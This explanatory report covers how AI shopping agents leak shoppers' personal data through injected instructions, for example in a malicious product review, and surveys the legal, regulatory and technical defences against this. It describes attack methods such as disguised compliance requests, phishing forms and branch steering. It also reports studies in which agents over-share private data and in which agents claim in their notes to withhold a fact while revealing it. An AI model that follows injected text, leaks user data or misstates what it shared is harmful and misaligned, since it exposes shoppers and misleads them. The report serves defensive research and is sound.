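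A name and home address alone do not trigger California's law, so the coffee grinder shopper might have no right to a notice there, even if the agent's maker knew what had happened.

| Rule | What triggers it | Deadline | Would it apply to the coffee grinder leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: report to the regulator | The controller becomes aware of a breach | 72 hours, where feasible | Probably, unless a risk to the shopper is unlikely |
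| GDPR: notice to the shopper | The breach is likely to pose a high risk | Without undue delay | Only in some circumstances |
| California: notice to the shopper | A business discovers, or learns of, a breach of listed data | 30 days | No |
| US credit card dispute | The cardholder objects to a charge | 60 days after the statement | No, because the charge is correct |

The login that Comet took from 1Password is on California's list, but the law covers data that a business maintains. If the agent copies a password from a vault open on the user's own computer, it is debatable whether any business was breached.

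### What regulators have said about agents

Privacy regulators have paid growing attention to agents in 2026, and the AEPD has discussed injected instructions in the most detail. Its guidelines describe leaks through web addresses, the method that Lan and colleagues tested. The AEPD also endorses a minimum rule, similar to Willison's lethal trifecta, that an agent should not process uncontrolled content, access sensitive information and act automatically all at once without human supervision. A shopping agent that buys without asking would break this rule.

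In September 2026, the AEPD announced the first breach reported to it in which the attacker had used an AI agent. *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent logged in to an organisation's system, found a flaw and was able to alter personal data and read invoices. This differed from an attack through injected instructions because the agent was working for the intruder. The affected organisation had at least noticed the attack, and it supplied the details, which the AEPD had yet to analyse.

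The Irish regulator has obtained the most concrete promises. Several companies agreed to drop plans to train AI models on private messages that their agents could read. These promises cover only training, so they would not stop an injected instruction from leaking the same messages. The regulator says it is still examining other data protection problems with agents.

In *AI'll get that* (2026), the ICO said it would work with developers throughout the year to make sure they understood the law. None of these statements announces a penalty for a leak caused by an injected instruction, which is unsurprising when shoppers have little chance to notice and complain.

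### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The best-known lawsuit over a shopping agent is mainly about whether the agent may enter Amazon's site, though it also involves customer data. On October 31, 2025, Amazon's lawyer demanded that Perplexity stop its Comet agent from shopping there without identifying itself. The letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), alleged that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for data security. It also cited reports that Comet was vulnerable to injected instructions.

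Amazon sued four days later under federal and Californian computer-crime laws. It asked the court to make Perplexity identify every Amazon account Comet had accessed and destroy any unlawfully obtained data, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Perplexity replied that Comet stored login details only on the user's device. Local storage would not prevent a leak, since a hijacked agent can send data from the user's device.

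Amazon and Perplexity both have a financial interest in how the case presents the risk. Amazon earned $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025, and a shopping agent doesn't look at advertisements the way a person does. Perplexity accused Amazon of protecting that income. Amazon relied on published security research to show the danger to customers, but the loss it claimed was its own, including the cost of investigating and blocking Comet.

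A district court barred Perplexity's Comet agent from Amazon accounts in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit reversed the order on August 4. It held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, and called the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

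The Ninth Circuit's ruling on AI agents accessing Amazon does not make users responsible when an agent leaks data. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that the court limited its decision to the meaning of "access" in the computer-crime laws and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions in other contexts, including claims for harm to others. Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data, and a person can access a website without being the controller of everything their software does there.

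In its ruling, the court noted that Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what legal risk this creates for Perplexity's users. A shopper who suspected a leak might hesitate to tell Amazon if that meant admitting to using a forbidden agent. The case has returned to the district court, where Amazon can continue to pursue it.

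## Tests of defences and of ways to detect a leak

Since the shopper may never learn of a leak, protection depends mainly on software that blocks it or detects it afterwards. In the coffee grinder purchase, software could act when the malicious review enters the model's context, when the model writes the command to contact the outside website, or when the request is about to be sent. Recent models resist injected instructions far better than older ones, but their developers can't predict which attacks will succeed. Limits on where data may go can stop a leak even after the model has followed injected instructions, but they are hard to apply to shopping because the agent has to give a name and address to shops it has never visited.

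### Training and page screening

Developers train models on known attacks so that they ignore instructions in web pages. A well-trained model would treat the attacker's review as an opinion about a grinder and continue shopping. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that attacks on ChatGPT mostly try to send information from the conversation to a third party, and that most of them fail because the model refuses.

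Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the company's original browser test succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without additional safeguards. The test dates from the extension's pilot, so this result mainly shows that the models resist kinds of attack Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic's help page still warns that letting Claude use websites "carries inherent risks".

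Attacks that look like ordinary business are harder to resist. OpenAI describes one from 2025 that used an email written as a colleague's follow-up about staff changes. The email included an instruction for the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to an outside site, presented as a compliance step. The attack worked in half of the tests. The review in the coffee grinder example uses the same approach.

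Detectors, also called classifiers, can screen each page before the agent acts on it. OpenAI says these detectors usually miss well-developed attacks, because detecting one requires recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on 500 pages with injected instructions and 500 clean ones. They are not the team that built StakeBench. The table combines their results for five kinds of page, such as Reddit threads and online forms.

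| Detector | Malicious pages missed | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WebSentinel | 0.2% | 26.4% |
| WARD | 0.6% | 32.8% |
| PromptArmor | 3.6% | 29.0% |
| BrowseSafe | 55.2% | 28.2% |
| DataSentinel | 78.8% | 22.4% |

BrowseSafe comes from Perplexity, the maker of Comet. WebSentinel missed almost no malicious pages, but its false alarms would make it very hard to use for shopping. If an agent opened ten clean pages per purchase, and WebSentinel flagged each one independently at the rate found in the test, about 95% of purchases would have at least one false alarm. The true figure for shops could be lower, since none of the test pages was a product page. The clean pages also came from the real web while the malicious ones were mostly synthetic, which may have affected the results.

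Chrome uses a classifier as one of several layers of defence. The classifier checks every page the agent sees and can block actions that the page has prompted, according to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). Parker, who works on Chrome's security team, acknowledges that it can't flag everything.

### Checking actions against the user's request

Chrome also has a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which approves or vetoes each action the main model proposes. The critic receives only a description of the action, not raw page content, so instructions in a malicious review can't reach it directly. After a veto, the main model tries another approach, and the user can take over if it keeps failing.

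In the coffee grinder purchase, the critic would see a proposal to send a name and address to an outside website, but not the reason given in the review. That should make it harder to fool. However, it also wouldn't see page content that might show whether the site belonged to a courier or a payment company. It would miss the leak if it approved every plausible recipient, but rejecting every unfamiliar site would block some real orders. Parker gives no figures for either kind of error.

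Anthropic likewise says that Claude in Chrome blocks actions that don't match the user's request. The closest published test is of Task Shield, a similar check. It stopped most attacks in Lee and colleagues' experiment, but most of the attacks that got through were hidden from the user.

### How an agent gets around the same-origin policy

Other defences try to restore the separation that the same-origin policy enforces in conventional browsers. An origin consists of three parts of a page's address: the scheme, such as http or https, the host name and the port number. For a page $w$,

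$$o(w) = (\text{scheme}(w), \text{host}(w), \text{port}(w))$$

The browser lets a script (a small program) on page $w_k$ read data from page $w_s$ only if $o(w_k) = o(w_s)$. All three parts of the origin have to match, so even the http and https versions of one page have different origins.

The policy doesn't stop people from copying text between sites, because they know what they are copying and have chosen to do it. An agent can also copy text between sites, but without the user's knowledge, and an injected instruction on one site can make it enter data from another site there. Wang and colleagues compare the injected instruction to a script that runs on the agent instead of in the browser.

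Their benchmark, SOPBench, measures how often this happens. The agent first does a task that involves private data, such as looking up an order in a shop account. It then does an ordinary task, such as replying to a post, on another site where the attacker has planted an instruction to disclose the data. The benchmark covers ten kinds of private page and five kinds of destination. A run counts as a violation only if the agent types exactly the data the attacker wanted, so partial leaks don't count.

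The researchers operated the commercial browsers by hand and tested each combination three times. ChatGPT Atlas, running on GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaked it in 92 of 150. When the private data came from a shop account, Atlas leaked it in 12 of 15 runs, and Comet in 31 of 45 across three models. These rates are far above those in Anthropic's own tests, probably because the attacks, models and surrounding software were all different.

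SOPBench also tests a leak that involves no attacker. One site's page was embedded in another's, and the user asked the agent to summarise everything visible and put the summary in a text box. The agent copied the embedded site's private data into the outer page every time. It never copied private data from one site to the other when it visited them one after the other with no injected instruction.

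### Asking before data crosses between sites

Wang and colleagues' defence, SOPGuard, adds labels to the data an agent handles:

1. When the agent reads a page, the software labels the content with the page's origin.
2. When the agent writes something new, such as a summary, the model identifies which earlier items it used, and the new text inherits their labels.
3. When the agent is about to type text $x$ into page $w_k$, the software compares the text's set of labels, $O_x$, with the page's origin.
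4. If any label differs, the software pauses the agent and asks the user to approve or deny the action.

The condition for asking is

$$\exists\, o \in O_x : o \neq o(w_k)$$

SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero on SOPBench and made tasks take 2–6% longer. On three sets of general browsing tasks, the agent scored about the same with SOPGuard as without it. Those scores were low, between 0.16 and 0.53 out of 1, so the tests provide little evidence of how SOPGuard would affect an agent that usually succeeds.

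Labelling everything the agent has ever read would be simpler, but it would cause many unnecessary warnings. Relying on the model to trace the text's sources avoids most of these warnings, and two of the three models traced them accurately with data from up to ten sites. Relying on the model also gives attackers a new target, but the researchers' attacks on the labelling raised the violation rate only slightly.

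The zero also depends on the user, because SOPGuard asks for approval and people often approve harmful requests. SOPGuard might not ask in the coffee grinder example, because the shopper's address comes from details the agent already had on file and, by the paper's definitions, would have no origin label to compare. SOPGuard also allows data to move within one site, so it would not stop an agent from posting a shop customer's address in that shop's reviews, which is how agents leaked data in StakeBench.

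Browsers can also restrict the agent's access to the user's logins, although this doesn't protect the delivery address. Brave said in December 2025 that the agent it was testing would run in a separate browser profile, without the user's existing logins. Chrome asks the user before its agent opens banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password, and the model can't read stored passwords directly.

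### Checks on addresses before loading

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a safeguard that checks each web address before ChatGPT loads it automatically, to prevent leaks through the address itself. OpenAI maintains an index of public web addresses, which it collects without access to users' conversations. If the exact address is in the index, ChatGPT can load it automatically. If not, the safeguard tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

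A web address containing the coffee grinder shopper's name and street would almost certainly not be in the index. Since the software compares exact addresses, it doesn't have to recognise an injected instruction or judge whether a site is honest. In its March post, OpenAI says the safeguard can also show the user the data the agent is about to send, and that it covers page loads in Atlas. Chrome similarly limits model-written addresses to known public ones.

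OpenAI says this protects only against leaks through the address itself. The phishing page in F-Secure's experiment collected the shopper's details through a form, and such a page can have an ordinary public address. An agent's choice among several public addresses can also reveal something about the user. Stopping these leaks requires controlling where the agent types and clicks.

### Why shopping makes allowlists hard

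The allowlist in Lan and colleagues' test blocked every leak, but that agent only had to summarise a page. Shoppers often want an agent to find a shop for them, in which case nobody can list the shop's website in advance. The shop may then pass the agent to a payment company, an address-checking service or a courier, each with its own website. The agent has to submit personal data to some of these sites.

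A list of well-known shops would exclude many small ones, and OpenAI says strict lists can produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

Chrome's designers propose drawing up the list during the task. A gating function, which receives no untrusted page content, selects the relevant sites and marks each as either read-only or open to clicking and typing as well. For the coffee grinder, review sites could be read-only, and the agent could type only at the chosen shop. The request to the attacker's site would fail unless the gating function classed that site as relevant to the order.

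Parker says the first version was simpler and tracked only the sites where the agent may both read and act. The post reports no test of how often the gating function admits a harmful site or excludes a necessary one.

OpenAI also offers a much stricter setting, Lockdown Mode, which limits outbound requests by disabling ChatGPT's agent mode and restricting browsing to stored copies of pages (OpenAI, *Lockdown Mode*). It became available on personal accounts in June 2026, and Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, wrote that it "looks really good to me". It largely removes the ability to send data out, which is one part of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta. But OpenAI lists shopping agents among the features that don't work in Lockdown Mode.

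### Tracking where data came from

A more flexible approach lets the agent send data but stops web page text from determining where private data goes. The best-known example is CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. Separate software runs the program, tags each value with its origin, and checks a policy before every tool call.

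For the coffee grinder, the plan might be to search for grinders under $80, have the quarantined model extract each one's price and rating, and order the best one. Only the quarantined model would read the attacker's review, and it can return a value but can't add a step to the plan. The review could still make it return a false rating, so the shopper might buy a worse grinder, but the shopper's address would not leak.

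That holds if the shopper has named the shop. If the agent has to find one, the shop's web address comes from search results, which are untrusted text. A strict policy would then block the order or ask the shopper, and a loose one would let text on a page determine who receives the shopper's address. Separating the two models can't solve this, because the task requires outside information to determine the recipient.

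Sources disagree about how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the reduction on AgentDojo as comparatively modest and says CaMeL is much more secure than filtering tools or marking off untrusted text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL that showed a sharper trade-off. Every attack failed with the policies on, but task completion collapsed. When the policies were off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. The reduction in task completion therefore seems to depend heavily on the policies and models.

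Websites make planning even harder, because the planning model has to write the plan without seeing any pages. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plans had to cover everything the agent might encounter, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. They averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches on AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without this protection.

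It was also still vulnerable to what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, in which false content on the screen makes the agent take a branch already in its plan. In their example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, and the agent clicks on it because the plan includes a step for dealing with such notices. An attacker can misuse the plan's existing actions this way but can't add new ones. The researchers left out CaMeL's data policies because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen.

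### SPIDES and labels from the shop

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) brings data tracking closer to ordinary shopping. It relies on website operators to label parts of their pages. A shop would mark customer reviews as untrusted and a customer's account details as private, and would list the sites allowed to receive those details. The software hides untrusted and private text from the agent behind placeholders. The agent can have a quarantined model process the hidden text, or read it directly under tighter restrictions for the rest of the task.

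Two conditions determine what the agent may do without approval:

- $P_T$ holds if no untrusted text has entered the agent's context or the details of the proposed action.
- $P_F$ holds if the destination is allowed to receive all the private data that the action might send.

Actions that might use the shopper's account on a trusted site require $P_T$. An action that only sends data requires at least one of $P_T$ and $P_F$.

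In the coffee grinder purchase, the agent would see that a review exists but not its text, and it could place the order without approval. If it revealed the text to weigh the review, $P_T$ would fail from then on, and the agent would need the shopper's approval for each click at the shop. It would also need approval to send the address to the attacker, since only the shopper and the shop are allowed to receive it.

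Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 linked websites, with 56 harmless tasks, 56 attacks and five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They assumed that an attacker could dictate a model's output whenever untrusted text reached the model. Under this assumption, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against SPIDES, 53–73% against SOPGuard, and 5–7% against UCM, a defence that hides text written by a site's users.

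SOPGuard scored zero in its own paper but did badly in this test, because many of the attacks stayed within one site or made the agent do something harmful without moving data between sites. The test's assumption about the models makes the attack success rates much higher than an ordinary attacker would achieve. The test is useful for comparing safeguards outside the model, but it doesn't predict how often shoppers would lose data.

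SPIDES completed 67–86% of the harmless tasks, depending on the model. On two of the five models, it completed more than any other set-up, including an agent with no defence. One reason was that SPIDES hid passwords and phishing messages from Claude, which avoided some refusals. SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. The tests assumed that the user always told safe requests from unsafe ones.

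The need for labels is the biggest obstacle to using SPIDES for shopping. Unlabelled parts of a trusted site count as trusted, so if a shop labelled nothing, malicious reviews would be trusted as much as its own prices. Zverev and colleagues argue that labelling would take little more effort than adding the accessibility information many sites already provide. But shops would have to do this work, and it would mainly benefit people who use agents.

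The test also assumed that any site may receive the user's own message. By the system's rules, $P_F$ would not protect an address typed there, so the agent could send it to the attacker without approval after revealing the review. An address in a labelled file would be safer. A shopping agent built this way would need to recognise personal details in the user's message and label them too.

### What payment safeguards cover

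Payment safeguards protect the shopper's money and card but do little to protect the shopper's address. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard can replace a card number with a token, a substitute that works only under set conditions, such as at one merchant or for one agent. A hijacked agent that holds only a token can't leak the real card number, and a stolen token would be hard to use elsewhere.

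Payment companies and AI developers have also designed protocols for purchases by agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses records called mandates, which are signed to make them hard to forge. Mandates can show the contents and price of the cart, that an agent took part in the payment, and the limits the user set, such as a maximum price.

In the coffee grinder example, the mandates would all be correct, showing the right product, the right price and the shopper's approval. They would contain no trace of the request to the attacker's website, because they describe only the purchase. Proving what else the agent sent would require a record of all its outbound requests.

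### Leaks with no injected instruction

Even a perfect detector of injected instructions would miss some leaks, because the pages involved contain no such instructions. Cheong and colleagues studied one kind in *GapLeak*, published in November 2026. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to return a product and supplies the item's name, the purchase date and the reason for the return. The shop's form also has a field for something the user didn't provide. The agent may search the user's account for it, read other private records while searching, and enter some of them in the form's optional fields.

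The forms contained no orders to the agent, but they did suggest that extra details would be helpful. In a separate comparison, agents had all the ordinary task materials, so no information was missing. On the plain return form, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an over-disclosure score of 2.6%, and GPT-5.4 scored zero. With the suggestions, their scores rose to 91.9% and 85.8%. (The score combines how many kinds of unauthorised data the agent submitted and how sensitive they were.)

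Telling the agent to use only approved sources raised the share of runs that completed the task without unauthorised disclosure from 10% to 23%, averaged over all scenarios and agent systems. However, it also lowered the share of runs that completed the task at all to about 30%.

A check just before the agent submits a form worked better. A separate model compares each field with the material the user supplied and clears optional fields containing information beyond it. In tests with three models, this cut the average over-disclosure score from 32.4% to 1.2% without reducing task completion. The check doesn't clear required fields, because that could make the task fail, and some private data still got through in them.

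This check would not stop the coffee grinder leak, because it tests whether the user supplied the data, and the shopper did supply their name and address. The problem in that purchase is the recipient, so a shopping agent would need to check both where the data came from and who receives it.

*AgentTell* (Shahriar and colleagues, September 2026) studied leaks in which an agent reveals private facts only through the link it chooses. Agents that had learned a private fact chose a general option in 31.2% of sessions, compared with 87.2% for agents that had not. Because the researchers varied the facts and shuffled the options, a preference for particular links can't explain the difference.

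In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it wouldn't share the private fact it had learned, but it revealed the fact in 57% of those sessions. Facts that the agent had needed for its earlier task leaked about twice as much as facts it had merely come across.

A check on web addresses would find nothing wrong, since every link is ordinary. SPIDES could also allow the click if both sites were on the trusted list, because no untrusted text would have influenced it. Shahriar and colleagues recommend that agents consider what a choice reveals and prefer the general option when it also completes the task. They also suggest limiting the information an agent carries from one task to the next, although clearing all of it would break tasks that depend on it.

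### Which records would show the leak

If every defence fails, the leak may still appear in a log. The table shows what each record would contain for the coffee grinder purchase.

| Record | Who holds it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's trace | The agent's maker, if it keeps traces | The review, the command and the data sent |
| Browser history | The shopper, or the agent's maker if the browser is remote | The outside page, if the agent opened it as a page, but not what it typed there |
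| Network log | The shopper, an employer or an internet provider | Usually the outside site's name, but not the encrypted contents |
| The shop's server log | The shop | The purchase, but not the leak |
| Payment records | The bank and the card network | The purchase, but not the leak |
| The outside site's server log | The attacker | The name and address |

The agent's maker usually has the best evidence of a leak, and the shopper has little. Workplaces are better placed than people shopping at home, who have no administrator to review records for them. OpenAI says that eligible business and education administrators can review activity records for some connected apps.

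The maker also knows the shopper's address, so its software could search outbound requests for it. In the coffee grinder purchase, the search would show the address going to both the shop and the attacker. In real orders, the address may also go to a courier or a payment company, so some alerts would be false. An exact search would also miss data that the agent had reworded or split up, and facts that it revealed only by choosing a link.

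### Why most alerts would be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Take an invented example in which a company runs one million shopping sessions and attackers hijack 100 of them. The detector catches 95% of the hijacked sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, for a total of 10,094. The chance that any given alert is real is

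$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{0.95 \times 100}{0.95 \times 100 + 0.01 \times 999{,}900} = \frac{95}{10{,}094} \approx 0.9\%$$

A reviewer would have to read about 106 traces to find one real attack. Reading the full set at five minutes per trace would take about 840 hours. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one normal session in 10,500. The detectors that Wang and colleagues tested wrongly flagged more than one clean page in five.

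This matters much more if each alert interrupts a shopper or leads to a breach notice than if the software acts automatically and a false alarm does little harm, for example when the agent skips a review.

The agent's maker could detect leaks more reliably by comparing sessions. One malicious review might hijack many agents, and their traces would all contain the same text and might show data going to the same unfamiliar site. False alerts would probably have less in common. A single shopper can't make this comparison, and the comparison wouldn't reveal an attack aimed at one person.

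Software could also compare the agent's final answer with the requests the agent sent. Shahriar and colleagues recommend checking privacy assurances this way. In the coffee grinder purchase, the agent says only that the grinder is on its way, so there is no false assurance to catch. The software would have to add a list of every site that received the shopper's name and address.
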